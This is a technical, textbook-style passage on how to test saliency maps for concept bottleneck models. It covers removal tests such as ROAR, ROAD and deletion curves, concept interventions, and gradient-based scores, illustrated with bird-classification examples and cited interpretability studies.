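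As described earlier, linear label predictors can divide weight freely between concepts that always occur together. If "yellow belly" (a) and "yellow breast" (d) are such a pair, adding 10(a − d) to a logit changes no training prediction but lowers the gradient for the breast by 10. Unlike the curve in b, this term changes how the model responds to corrections. If a user sets d to 0 and leaves a at 1, it raises the logit by 10. The large gradient therefore describes the model accurately, but in a situation that never occurred in training.

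Changing the concept and querying the label predictor again distinguishes these two cases. The gradient disagrees with the effect of the full change for the curve but agrees with it for the yellow markings. Wang and colleagues note that misleading gradients do not affect methods that use only a model's outputs, such as SHAP. But they advise auditors to use several methods that differ as much as possible, because other manipulations can fool output-only methods.

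## Removal tests: what happens when the top-ranked concepts are taken away

If a saliency map ranks concepts correctly, removing the top-ranked ones should change the prediction more than removing others. To test this, we can remove the top-ranked concepts, rerun the label predictor, and compare the change in its prediction with the change from removing random concepts. Researchers developed these tests for pixels, and most of the known problems with them first appeared in that setting.

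### Deletion, insertion, sufficiency and comprehensiveness

A *deletion* curve shows the output as we remove concepts one by one, starting with the highest-ranked. An *insertion* curve starts with every concept removed and restores them in the same order. If Tₘ is the set of the m top-ranked concepts and r is the value that stands for "removed", then

D(m) = f(r for the concepts in Tₘ, ĉ for the rest)

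I(m) = f(ĉ for the concepts in Tₘ, r for the rest).

The usual summary is the area under the curve, which equals the curve's average height when the horizontal axis runs from 0 to 1. A good ranking gives a low area for deletion and a high one for insertion.

*Sufficiency* and *comprehensiveness* use one point on each curve. Zhu and Luo (2026), in *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, define them as relative changes in the logit of the true class, averaged over examples:

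Suff@k = average of [f(ĉ) − I(k)] / |f(ĉ)|

Comp@k = average of [f(ĉ) − D(k)] / |f(ĉ)|

A low Suff@k means the top k concepts are enough to produce the logit by themselves, and a high Comp@k means the logit falls sharply when they are removed.

The goldfinch predictor from earlier, 2a + b − 3c, has a logit of 1.7 when "yellow belly" (a) is 0.9, "black wing" (b) is 0.2 and "hooked bill" (c) is 0.1. The table shows its deletion curves when concepts are removed by setting them to 0.

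| Order of removal | Start | One removed | Two removed | All removed | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c (gradient × input) | 1.7 | −0.1 | −0.3 | 0 | 0.15 |
| c, a, b (absolute gradient) | 1.7 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0 | 1.02 |
| Average of all six orders | 1.7 | 1.13 | 0.57 | 0 | 0.85 |

Ranking concepts by absolute gradient does worse on the removal test than ranking them at random, although the gradient exactly describes the effect of small changes. The absolute gradient ranks "hooked bill" first, but removing the slight evidence for a hooked bill makes the model's goldfinch prediction stronger.

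With the gradient × input ranking, Suff@1 is −0.06 and Comp@1 is 1.06. Suff@1 is negative because "yellow belly" alone gives a logit of 1.8, which is higher than the logit from all three concepts together. When the predictor is linear with no bias, the logit is positive, and removed concepts are set to 0, the two scores always sum to 1, so Comp@1 adds no information beyond Suff@1.

Removal tests are more useful for non-linear predictors. The functions "a or b" and "a and b" have the same Integrated Gradients map when both concepts are present, but their removal scores differ. Suff@1, the drop in output when only the top-ranked concept is kept, and Comp@1, the drop when only that concept is removed, are both 0 for "or" and both 1 for "and".

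### Removing pixels and retraining

Early tests blanked out the top-ranked pixels of an image and measured how much a trained classifier's accuracy fell. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, objected that accuracy might fall only because the classifier had not seen partly blanked images in training. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on photographs damaged the same way reached 63.53%, so the photographs still contained most of the information needed to classify them.

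Their benchmark, *remove and retrain* (ROAR), therefore trains new networks after the removal. It ranks the pixels of every training and test image, replaces the top 10% to 90% with the average colour, trains five networks from scratch and measures their accuracy. A better ranking should remove more information and so lower accuracy further. The table gives accuracy after removing 90% of the pixels.

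| Ranking | ImageNet | Food-101 | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.5% | 68.4% | 38.1% |
| Gradient | 66.8% | 78.4% | 56.1% |
| IG | 68.2% | 80.9% | 60.3% |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.4% | 75.7% | 59.8% |
| SmoothGrad with squared gradients | 11.1% | 8.3% | 12.4% |

The three basic methods did worse than a random ranking. Squaring their scores, which ranks pixels by size regardless of sign, made them slightly better than random. A signed ranking removes strong evidence against a class last, even though that evidence is also informative. Squaring alone does not explain the much larger gain from averaging squared gradients over noisy copies of the image, and Hooker and colleagues left that question open.

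In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) found that the shape of the removed area can reveal the label. If the task is to say whether an object is on the left or the right, removing the pixels that a good map ranks highest removes the object, but a retrained network can still get the answer from the position of the hole. On CIFAR-10, a network that saw only which pixels were missing reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% with full images.

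An alternative, *remove and debias* (ROAD), fills each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, which makes the filled areas harder to detect. With fixed-value replacement and retraining, the ranking of eight saliency methods when the most important pixels were removed first was unrelated to their ranking when the least important were removed first (a rank correlation of −0.01). With the new filling, the correlation rose to 0.61. Retraining made little difference to the rankings, so ROAD leaves it out. Evaluating one saliency method this way took 33 seconds instead of 65 minutes.

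ROAD, like ROAR, seems to favour maps that remove solid patches of an image. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) blurred saliency maps before testing them. Blurring uses only the map, so it cannot add information about the model, yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of the 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78. Retraining on bird photographs gave 71.0% accuracy when a random half of the pixels was removed, but 28.2% when one random rectangle of the same area was removed.

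### Four ways to hide part of a breast scan

The replacement rule still affects results in current work. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, tested seven saliency methods on a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. They kept 116 of their 1,022 scans for testing. They removed patches of each scan in steps of 5%, without retraining the model, and recorded its confidence.

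They compared four ways of removing a patch. Two set it to extreme black or white values outside the range of the test scans, and a third used the darkest value in the scan. The fourth, *attention masking*, makes the transformer skip the patch. The table gives the area under the deletion curve for a random order and three of the methods, where lower is better.

| Replacement | Random | Grad-CAM | Gradient Attention Rollout | HiResCAM |
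|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.346 | 0.358 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.342 | 0.383 |
| Darkest value in the scan | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.327 | 0.388 |
| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 | 0.417 |

With black patches, no method was clearly better than random, probably because any black patch disrupts the network. With attention masking, which Poolpol and colleagues consider the most principled removal rule, the gap between the best methods and random grew from 0.009 to 0.176. They also report that the order of the two best methods depends on the rule, but their confidence intervals overlap, so the change in the gap is the stronger finding.

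The choice of class also mattered. Averaging Grad-CAM's maps over the three classes raised its deletion area from 0.336 to 0.475, close to the 0.512 for the random order. The study covers one model with 57% accuracy, so the ranking of methods may not hold elsewhere.

### Choosing a value for "removed"

A label predictor needs a number for every concept and usually has no equivalent of attention masking, so we have to choose a number that stands for "removed". The next table shows how much the goldfinch logit falls when we remove each concept in four ways. The third row uses assumed dataset averages of 0.1 for "yellow belly", 0.5 for "black wing" and 0.3 for "hooked bill".

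| "Removed" means | Yellow belly | Black wing | Hooked bill | Largest fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8 | 0.2 | −0.3 | yellow belly |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | −0.3 | 1.2 | hooked bill |
| Dataset average | 1.6 | −0.3 | 0.6 | yellow belly |
| Opposite value (1 − ĉ) | 1.6 | −0.6 | 2.4 | hooked bill |

For a linear predictor, switching a concept to the opposite value has twice the effect of switching it to 0.5, so the two rules rank concepts identically. Setting concepts to zero is the natural choice for finding which detected markings support the prediction. Switching to the opposite value is better for finding the concepts whose correction would change the prediction most.

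The replacement value can also decide which saliency map scores best. On a linear predictor, removing concepts in order of weight × (value − r), where r is the replacement value, gives the lowest possible deletion area. IG produces this order when its baseline equals r, so the best baseline is 0 if removed concepts are set to 0 and 0.5 if they are set to 0.5. Comparing these two baselines would show only which one matches the test.

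Correlated concepts also complicate removal tests. Suppose every bird in the training data has exactly one wing colour. Two label predictors with different weights can then agree on every real bird. For example, the first might have weights of 1 for black, 0 for brown and −1 for yellow, and the second weights of 3, 2 and 1 and a bias of −2. Setting "black wing" to 0 for a black-winged bird leaves it with no wing colour, and lowers the logit by 1 in the first predictor and by 3 in the second. Changing the wing from black to brown lowers it by 1 in both. It is therefore safer to change correlated concepts together, for example by copying their values from another bird.

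We could instead estimate the missing concept from the remaining ones, much as ROAD estimates a pixel from its neighbours. This keeps the combination of concepts realistic, but it can put back the information we meant to remove. If "yellow belly" and "yellow breast" always occur together, the estimate will restore the belly from the breast, so the output won't change even if the label predictor relies only on the belly.

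### Retraining tests the data more than the model

Retraining the label predictor after removing a concept, as ROAR does, has the same problem. If we remove "yellow belly", the new predictor can learn to use "yellow breast" instead. Accuracy then stays the same, so ROAR scores "yellow belly" as unimportant even though the original predictor depended on it entirely.

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until every redundant copy of the information is gone. For models that ignore some inputs, such as sparse linear models, they advise removing those inputs before retraining so that the new model cannot use them. That would solve the problem here, but it would not if the original predictor had given the breast a very small but nonzero weight.

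*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* shows how far the two kinds of test can differ. It ranks 370 concepts for CUB by average strength across the species and keeps only some of them. The table compares the original model's accuracy after the other concepts are removed with the accuracy of new models trained only on the concepts that were kept.

| Concepts kept | Original model, top-ranked | Retrained, top-ranked | Retrained, random |
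|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10.1% | 38.6% | 10.9% |
| 100 | 18.8% | 48.1% | 24.3% |
| 200 | 48.6% | 60.2% | 65.5% |
| 300 | 68.4% | 70.7% | 72.4% |

With the same 50 concepts, the retrained model is almost four times as accurate as the original. With 200 concepts, retraining on a random selection gives higher accuracy than retraining on the top-ranked ones, probably because more photographs had at least one of the random concepts (85.4%, compared with 82.9% for the top-ranked ones). That difference comes from the concept labels, so it is little evidence of which concepts the original model used.

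Song and colleagues give an example in which a retraining test gives a higher score to a map that does not depend on the model. An input consists of two coin flips, and the label is the result of the first. The model is equally likely to rely on either coin, and an explanation identifies the one it uses. Removing that coin destroys the information about the label only half the time. An explanation that always identifies the first coin, whichever one the model uses, scores higher because removing the first coin destroys the information every time.

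Missing concepts can reveal the label, just as missing pixels can. A linear label predictor has only one gradient map per species, so the same five concepts rank highest each time that species is predicted. If we replace those five with 0.5 and leave the others at 0 or 1, a flexible new predictor can identify the species from the positions of the 0.5s.

Something similar may have happened in another experiment from *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*. An object detector had checked each ImageNet training photograph only for the concepts listed for its true class. At test time, removing all concepts not listed for the true class raised the model's accuracy from 81.91% to 86.46%, probably because which concepts were removed depended on the correct answer. In a second version, which did not treat unlisted concepts as absent during training, the removal lowered accuracy only slightly, from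 81.44% to 80.86%, but changed 30.63% of the predictions. Accuracy can hide most of a removal's effect, so it is better to also count how often the prediction stays the same.

### Removal tests on concept scores

*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* also tests rankings for individual images without retraining. Its model computes one value for each concept from the image and another from the name of each class. It multiplies the two, scales the products and adds the five largest to get the score for the class. The products are never negative. Apart from the scaling, each product is gradient × input for that concept, so the test comes close to testing a gradient-based saliency map directly.

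The test keeps or removes the k concepts with the largest products. The control does the same with k concepts chosen at random from those that contribute positively to the prediction. With all concepts present, accuracy is 81.74% on ImageNet and 76.46% on CUB.

| Dataset | k | Keep top | Keep random | Remove top | Remove random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1 | 47.4% | 18.3% | 59.9% | 74.5% |
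| ImageNet | 3 | 79.2% | 54.9% | 12.9% | 47.8% |
| ImageNet | 5 | 81.7% | 76.4% | 3.9% | 22.1% |
| CUB | 1 | 40.4% | 19.2% | 43.2% | 58.8% |
| CUB | 3 | 72.6% | 57.2% | 7.6% | 27.2% |
| CUB | 5 | 76.5% | 75.0% | 2.0% | 8.5% |

The ranking outperforms the control in every row. The control is hard to beat because a typical prediction depends on only about ten concepts, so a random choice often includes important ones.

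Keeping the top five concepts preserves the prediction by design. The model uses only the five largest products for each class, so keeping the predicted class's five leaves its score unchanged before scaling, while the other classes can only lose evidence. The results for keeping one or three concepts are more informative, because they depend on whether the ranking correctly identifies which of the five matter most.

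Removing the top-ranked concepts takes evidence mainly from the predicted class, while a competing class with different concepts keeps most of its own. The 3.9% accuracy after removal therefore means that a different class usually scored highest. The remaining concepts may still have been informative.

Zhu and Luo ran a similar test on a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that rewrites a model's internal activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. The features have no preset names, so people interpret them by looking at the images that activate them. Three vision models, each with a linear classifier for ImageNet, shared the dictionary.

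When Zhu and Luo kept only the ten features that contributed most to the logit, the prediction stayed the same in 62–88% of cases, depending on the vision model. When they removed those ten instead, it stayed the same in 26–48% of cases. A dictionary of random directions did worse, which shows that the learned features concentrate the evidence better than random directions do, but doesn't test the ranking. To test the ranking, they would have needed to remove ten random features from the learned dictionary. This comparison matters because, in the ImageNet results above, removing five random concepts was enough to cut accuracy from 81.7% to 22.1%.

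### Rebuilding the output instead of removing concepts

In *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, Kumar and Ahuja reject removal tests for concept explanations. They argue that no replacement value is sure to delete one concept without affecting others, and that the altered values may be unlike any the model normally receives. They prefer to leave the input unchanged and check whether a person could calculate the model's output from the explanation.

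Their measure, *Surrogate Faithfulness* (SURF), multiplies each concept's value by its stated importance for a class, adds up the products, and compares the total for each class with the model's real logit. One error score is the average absolute difference between the logits over all classes. The other is half the sum of the absolute differences between the class probabilities, which is 0 for identical predictions and 1 for predictions with no overlap.

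The measure was tested on explanations of known quality. The probability error was 0 when the explanation used the weights of the model's own final layer. It rose to 0.862 with random importances, and to 0.883 when the concepts were random too. An earlier measure still gave a perfect score to the explanation with random importances, because it never used the importances.

The tests also covered seven methods that find concepts automatically in ordinary networks. On a ResNet-50 trained to recognise 101 kinds of object, a sparse autoencoder did best, with a probability error of 0.195. Another method, ICE, reproduced the network's top prediction 98.9% of the time, but its estimates of the network's confidence were far off, with an error of 0.628.

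Kumar and Ahuja treat concept bottleneck models as a separate case, but we can apply the same check to a label predictor. A linear predictor always passes because its weights and bias reproduce every logit. For "a or b", importances of 1 and 1 give the correct output for three of the four on-or-off combinations, but 2 instead of 1 when both concepts are present. The check requires the same importances for all examples because, if we added up a separate IG map for each one, completeness would guarantee the right total even if the map described the model poorly.

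Rebuilding the output avoids unrealistic inputs, but it cannot separate concepts that always occur together, because any division of the weight between them reproduces the output equally well. To find out which of them the model uses, we have to change one without the other, even though no real bird has the resulting combination.

### The scores do not depend on the names

Swapping the names of two concepts would not change the saliency maps, the removal scores or the SURF errors. A good removal score is therefore evidence that the map ranks the concept values correctly, whatever those values represent. If "black wing" leaks information about the species, removing it will change the prediction sharply, and a map that ranks it first will score well.

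The concept names need to be checked against the images. For 60 of the CUB concepts in *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, the language model GPT-4o judged whether the named concept matched photographs with the highest values for it and random photographs, without knowing which were which. It found a match in 67% of the high-value photographs and 31% of the random ones. The values are clearly related to their names, but about a third of the high-value photographs did not seem to match the concept.

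## Changing concepts by hand, and how gradient scores compare

A removal test needs a number that stands for "missing". In a concept bottleneck model, a person can instead enter the correct value for the photograph. If the encoder has missed a bird's black wing, for example, a person can set "black wing" to 1, rerun the label predictor and see whether the predicted species changes. This *concept intervention* also directly checks a saliency map, because changing a concept that ranks high on the map should change the output.

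### The procedure, and what it tests

For a knee X-ray, Koh and colleagues replaced a predicted reading with the radiologist's reading and recomputed the arthritis grade. They corrected the readings in a fixed order, starting with the one whose correction alone had helped most on a separate set of knees. Correcting two readings reduced the error in the grade from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

Changing concepts by hand is more complicated for birds because the sequential and joint label predictors take logits as input, and no finite logit corresponds to certainty that a concept is present. Koh and colleagues set a concept's logit to the 95th percentile of its training logits if the concept was present and to the 5th if it was absent. They also corrected related concepts together, since a wing's colour determines every wing-colour concept.

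The percentile rule affects how much a correction changes the label score. Suppose "black wing" has a weight of 1 and a logit of −1.4 (a probability of 0.2). Correcting the logit to the 95th percentile raises the label score by 4.4 if that percentile is 3, and by 9.4 if it is 8. On CUB, corrections improved the independent and sequential models but not the joint one, and Koh and colleagues suspected that this rule was partly responsible. Corrections worked better on a joint model whose label predictor took probabilities as input, although that model had a higher error before any correction (22.4% versus 19.9%).

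These interventions change a value inside the model, not the actual bird or knee. Setting "bone spur" to zero shows which grade the model would predict if its encoder had found no spur, but not how the patient's arthritis would progress without one. Intervening on the model is the right kind of change for checking a saliency map, because the map also describes the model.

Changing the concept in the image is a different experiment. Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022), in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, describe a measure for it called the *causal concept effect*:

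CaCE = E[f(x | do(c = 1))] − E[f(x | do(c = 0))].

Here f is the whole model, and "do" means that someone sets the concept and the image changes to match. Measuring this effect requires controlled pictures or a good image generator. Repainting a goldfinch's wing in a photograph could also change the encoder's values for the belly and the bill, especially if the encoder responds to the whole bird. Setting "black wing" by hand does not change those values. A gradient with respect to one concept also holds the others fixed, so setting the concept by hand is the fairer comparison.

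Yeh and colleagues use CaCE to show how TCAV, a gradient-based concept score, can mislead in an ordinary network. They imagine a classifier that depends only on an animal's colour, with data in which 90% of the cats are white and 90% of the dogs are black. TCAV measures how often a class score rises when the network's activations move slightly in the direction that represents a concept. The directions for "cat" and "white" may be so similar that TCAV gives "cat" a high score, even though changing the animal and keeping its colour would have no effect. In a concept bottleneck model, each concept has its own input to the label predictor, which removes this particular confusion.

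### True values, wrong values and accuracy

A concept can seem much more or less important depending on whether it is set to its true value or to the wrong one. The goldfinch predictor 2a + b − 3c gives a logit of 1.7 when the encoder's values are 0.9 for "yellow belly", 0.2 for "black wing" and 0.1 for "hooked bill". The bird is a goldfinch, so the true values are 1, 1 and 0. In the table, the label is yes-or-no, a positive logit means "goldfinch", and the loss is ln(1 + e^−logit).

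| Quantity | Yellow belly | Black wing | Hooked bill | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 1.8 | 0.2 | −0.3 | yellow belly |
| Change in logit with the true value | +0.2 | +0.8 | +0.3 | black wing |
| Fall in loss with the true value | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.04 | black wing |
| Change in logit with the wrong value | −1.8 | −0.2 | −2.7 | hooked bill |
| Prediction with the wrong value | changes | stays | changes | – |

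The true values help most for "black wing" because the encoder made its largest mistake there. None of the corrections changes the accuracy, since the prediction was already right. For a linear predictor, correcting concept i changes the logit by

wᵢ(cᵢ − ĉᵢ),

the weight times the encoder's error. If the encoder was right, the change is zero however large the weight is.

Setting each concept to both its true and its wrong value removes this dependence on the encoder. The logits for the two values differ by 2 for the belly, 1 for the wing and 3 for the bill, which equal the absolute gradients. To test whether a saliency map describes a label predictor correctly, we should therefore compare the map with these differences, because the effects of corrections alone also depend on the encoder's mistakes.

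Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, give a general measure of how much interventions help, which they call *intervenability*:

E[L(f(ĉ), y) − L(f(c′), y)].

L is the loss on the label, and c′ is the edited set of concept values. The average is over examples and edits drawn from a distribution π, which specifies which concepts are changed and how. π can describe correcting five random concepts, correcting the least certain ones, or entering wrong values. The measure is positive if the edits reduce the loss on average, so the single corrections above contribute 0.03, 0.09 and 0.04. An intervenability figure is hard to interpret without knowing π, just as a removal score is hard to interpret without knowing the replacement value.

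Laguna and colleagues note that intervenability is loosely related to permutation importance, which shuffles one input across examples and measures how much the loss rises. Both measure changes in performance. A model with a perfect encoder has zero intervenability for corrections because there is nothing to correct, even if its predicted label depends entirely on the concepts.

High intervenability doesn't require a bottleneck either. To intervene on ordinary networks, Laguna and colleagues trained a *probe* to predict concepts from the internal activations, then adjusted the activations until the probe's output matched the values a person had chosen. Because intervenability is differentiable, they could also train networks to increase it. On chest X-rays, ordinary networks fine-tuned this way were more intervenable than concept bottleneck models.

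### A gradient score for choosing corrections

Checking 112 concepts by eye takes time, so a user would like to know which to check first. Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, compared six ways of choosing. One of them, *contribution of concept on target prediction* (CCTP), is a version of gradient × input:

sᵢ = Σⱼ |ĉᵢ · ∂fⱼ/∂ĉᵢ|,

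where fⱼ is the output for class j and the sum runs over all classes.

| Criterion | Concept to correct first | Depends on the label predictor? |
|---|---|---|
| Random | any | no |
| UCP | the one whose predicted value is closest to 0.5 | no |
| LCP | the one furthest from its true value | no |
| CCTP | the one with the highest gradient score | yes |
| ECTP | the one expected to change the class probabilities most | yes |
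| EUDTP | the one expected to make the class prediction most certain | yes |

LCP needs the true concept values in advance, so it serves only as a reference. ECTP and EUDTP set each concept to 0 and then to 1, rerun the label predictor each time, and weight the two results by the probabilities the encoder assigns to those values.

On CUB, halving the species error took 43 random corrections per photograph but only 12 guided by uncertainty (UCP). After 20 corrections, random choice had reduced the error by less than 4 percentage points and UCP by more than 16. On SkinCon, a set of 3,230 photographs of skin conditions, ECTP was the best criterion that did not need the true values, though its advantage over random choice was smaller. Random choice did clearly worse than the alternatives, including CCTP, in almost all of these tests.

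CCTP lost its advantage over random choice when Shin and colleagues corrected whole groups of concepts on CUB. Halving the error took 11 of the 28 groups with random choice and 7 with UCP. They suspect that averaging the scores within each group loses information. Group size may also contribute, because averaging can rank a small group above a large one that matters more. For example, a bird has only one bill shape, so usually one concept in that group has a high value, and the average is roughly that concept's score divided by the size of the group.

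CCTP also gained little when a batch of photographs shared one budget of corrections. With the other criteria, a shared budget allowed more corrections on hard photographs and fewer on easy ones. Shin and colleagues attribute the difference to their linear label predictor, whose gradients are the same for every photograph. The gradient part of the score therefore cannot be used to identify hard photographs, whereas many uncertain concepts in one photograph are a useful sign that it is hard.

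In artificial data, CCTP worked best when most concepts were absent and a few large contributions stood out. It became less useful as the share of absent concepts fell toward half, where many contributions are of similar size.

### Usefulness for correction is not faithfulness

CCTP can describe the label predictor exactly and still select the wrong concepts to correct. In a linear predictor that takes concept probabilities as input, correcting a concept that is truly absent changes a class score by |wᵢ|ĉᵢ, which equals that class's term in CCTP. If the concept is truly present, the change is |wᵢ|(1 − ĉᵢ). The score therefore matches the effect of correcting a false positive but is nearly zero for a concept that the encoder has missed altogether. If "black wing" is 0.02 when it should be 1, its term is 0.02 times the size of the weight, while correcting it would change the class score by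 0.98 times the size of the weight.

The problem is worse when the label predictor takes concept logits as input, because gradient × input is then largest for the concepts with the most extreme logits. These are the concepts the encoder predicts most confidently and, if its confidence tracks its accuracy, is least likely to get wrong.

A better gradient score would include the chance of a mistake. If the encoder's probabilities are accurate, the concept is present with probability ĉᵢ, and the expected size of the correction to a class score is

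ĉᵢ · |wᵢ|(1 − ĉᵢ) + (1 − ĉᵢ) · |wᵢ|ĉᵢ = 2|wᵢ|ĉᵢ(1 − ĉᵢ).

This score multiplies the gradient by a measure of uncertainty. For our goldfinch, the scores are 0.36 for the belly, 0.32 for the wing and 0.54 for the bill. The user would still check the bill first, although the wing is the real mistake, because nobody knows in advance which values are wrong.

The success of UCP and LCP is the clearest sign that Shin and colleagues' comparison concerns more than the label predictor f. Neither criterion depends on f, so both would select the same concepts to correct even if we replaced f with a predictor that ignored half of the concepts. Yet LCP performed exceptionally well across the datasets, which suggests that a large part of the task was finding the encoder's mistakes, and even a completely faithful map of f cannot show where those are.

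CCTP also differs from the map a user would normally inspect because it sums over all 200 species, including hundreds of weights for species that the photograph could not plausibly show. Like class logits, it also changes when the same term is added to every class. For the earlier goldfinch and crow predictors, its scores are 2.7 for the belly, 0.6 for the wing and 0.4 for the bill. Adding 10 to the "black wing" weight of both classes leaves every prediction unchanged but raises the wing's score to 4.6, the highest of the three. A poor result for CCTP is therefore weak evidence against a map of the difference between two likely species.

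Saving computing time is a weak reason to use a gradient here. Shin and colleagues timed one run of the CUB label predictor at about 0.03 milliseconds. ECTP needs 2k + 2 runs for k concepts, so CUB's 112 concepts need 226 runs, which take about 7 milliseconds. Judging by the dataset's records, a person takes about 0.7 seconds to label a concept, so running ECTP takes roughly 1% as long as correcting one concept by hand.

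### Attribution scores and effects inside a language model

Xie and Al-Moubayed directly compared gradient-based scores with intervention effects, using features of GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters, instead of named concepts. The features come from a sparse autoencoder, the kind of learned dictionary that Zhu and Luo also used. It represents the model's activations at layer 7 as combinations of a few of its 32,768 features.

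Xie and Al-Moubayed trained two classifiers to predict whether a one-sentence film review is positive from the features at its last word or punctuation mark. These classifiers act as label predictors. The linear one was 76.1% accurate. For the comparison, they kept the 116 features that had a non-zero weight in the linear classifier and were active in at least 5% of reviews. A small neural network that read only these features was 73.5% accurate.

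They then either set a feature to zero (*ablation*) or added a fixed amount to it, scaled to the feature's usual strength (*steering*). After each change, they ran the rest of GPT-2 and measured how far its next-word prediction had shifted between "wonderful" and "awful". To control for the autoencoder's own errors, they compared each result with a run in which the autoencoder rewrote the activations with no feature changed.

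The table compares attribution scores, averaged over 2,000 reviews, with the effects of steering at the last position. "Size" is the rank correlation between absolute scores and absolute effects. "Direction" is the same correlation with the signs of both kept.

| Classifier | Score | Size | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | SHAP, IG and gradient × input (identical) | 0.256 | −0.054 |
| Linear | weight | 0.096 | 0.410 |
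| Neural | SHAP | 0.279 | −0.157 |
| Neural | IG | 0.278 | −0.046 |
| Neural | gradient × input | 0.197 | −0.031 |

The three attribution methods' rankings for the neural classifier correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80, much more closely than with the effects of intervention. Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that agreement between methods should not replace a test by intervention. The correlations of 0.256, 0.278, 0.279 and 0.410 remained significant after correction for the number of tests. When they instead drew 20 features at random, repeated this ten times and corrected across all the tests, no correlations remained significant.

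These correlations could be low because the scores describe the classifiers wrongly, or because the classifiers use the features differently from GPT-2. The scores explain the classifiers, but Xie and Al-Moubayed measured the effects in GPT-2 because they wanted to know which features matter to the language model. A classifier can rely on a feature that accompanies positive reviews even if the feature has no influence on GPT-2's next word.

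For the linear classifier, the scores measure exactly how much each feature moves the output away from its value for an average review. The size correlation of only 0.256 therefore cannot mean that the scores misdescribe the classifier in this sense. The remaining reasons are that the classifier differs from GPT-2 and that the scores measure something different from the effect of steering. Steering adds a chosen amount to a feature, which changes the linear classifier's output by the weight times that amount, whatever the feature's value was before.

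The averaging also explains much of the poor result for direction. In the linear classifier, a feature's average score is

wⱼ × (average value in the 2,000 reviews − average value in the baseline).

A random split of one dataset produced both the 2,000 reviews and the 100 reviews whose mean is the baseline. The expected difference between the two averages is therefore zero, and the sign of the actual difference is mostly chance. If a feature with a positive weight averages 0.50 in the 2,000 reviews and 0.53 in the baseline, its score is negative. The plain weight does not have this problem, which probably helps explain why its correlation with the direction of the effects is much higher, at 0.410.

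Scores for individual reviews are closer to what a user sees for a single photograph. Xie and Al-Moubayed tested these scores by ablating features in 100 reviews. Among the features active in a review, the linear classifier's scores correlated with the effects of ablation at 0.20 for size and 0.14 for direction, and the neural classifier's at 0.08 and 0.09. Including inactive features raised the size correlations to 0.41 and 0.35, partly because ablating an inactive feature has no effect and scores for one review reflect which features are active.

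### Added words and deleted words

A low correlation might also mean the experiment was too insensitive to detect a good map. To check this, Xie and Al-Moubayed edited reviews so that they knew where the change in sentiment came from. They took some reviews that contained exactly one word from a list of sentiment words and deleted that word. They also added a short clause, such as "it was wonderful", to neutral reviews. They then tested whether the attribution scores ranked the features whose activation had changed above randomly chosen ones. The results are AUROC values, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

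| Edit | Scores for the review | Average scores | Linear weights | Shifts in the expected direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment clause added | 0.792 | 0.792 | 0.610 | 70% |
| Sentiment word deleted | 0.520 | 0.509 | 0.503 | 77% |

The scores identified features affected by adding a word but none affected by deleting one, even though GPT-2's preference shifted in the expected direction more often after deletions. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion makes small changes to many features, so no single one stands out. They advise against concluding that no feature carries the information just because an ablation has no effect.

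The 0.792 is weaker evidence for maps of individual examples, because the average scores, which are the same for every review, did just as well as scores computed for the review in question. The added words seem to have activated features that matter for sentiment in general, so a fixed list of such features was enough to find them. Scores for the particular review did help predict the size of a feature's contribution to the edit, with a correlation of 0.536 for additions, compared with 0.458 for the average scores.

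These figures don't apply directly to a concept bottleneck model, where we can intervene on the same function that the map explains. If the label predictor is linear and the baseline matches the intervention, gradient × (input − baseline) predicts the intervention's effects exactly. The results are more relevant to a concept model built as a stand-in for another network, because a map of the stand-in can be exact without explaining much about that network.

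### When correct values make predictions worse

A correct intervention does not always improve the prediction. The leaky predictor from earlier, 100 × "black wing" + 2 × "yellow belly" − 95, separates goldfinches from crows because the encoder gives "black wing" a value of 0.97 for goldfinches and 0.91 for crows, although their wings are equally black. Suppose a user confirms that a crow's wing is black and changes 0.91 to 1. The logit rises from −4 to 5, and the model now predicts a goldfinch. The saliency map still describes the model accurately, since the gradient of 100 multiplied by the change of 0.09 gives exactly this rise of 9.

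Something similar can happen in trained models. Koh and colleagues trained a joint model on knee X-rays with a very small weight on the concept loss, and replacing its predicted concept values with the true ones slightly increased its error. On SkinCon, Shin and colleagues found that correcting concepts increased the error of sequential and joint models, whichever criterion they used to choose which concepts to correct. They suspect that the 22 concepts are too few for the task and that leakage may be involved.

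Interventions can also increase error, depending on which concept values count as "correct". When part of a bird is hidden, Koh and colleagues set the concepts for that part to 0, which the label predictor treats as "absent". Shin and colleagues did this on CUB photographs for which the encoder had already predicted every concept correctly, so interventions should have changed nothing, but the error rose to more than seven times its starting value. A black tern whose wing is out of view still belongs to a species with black wings, so entering 0 for "black wing" is evidence against the correct species.

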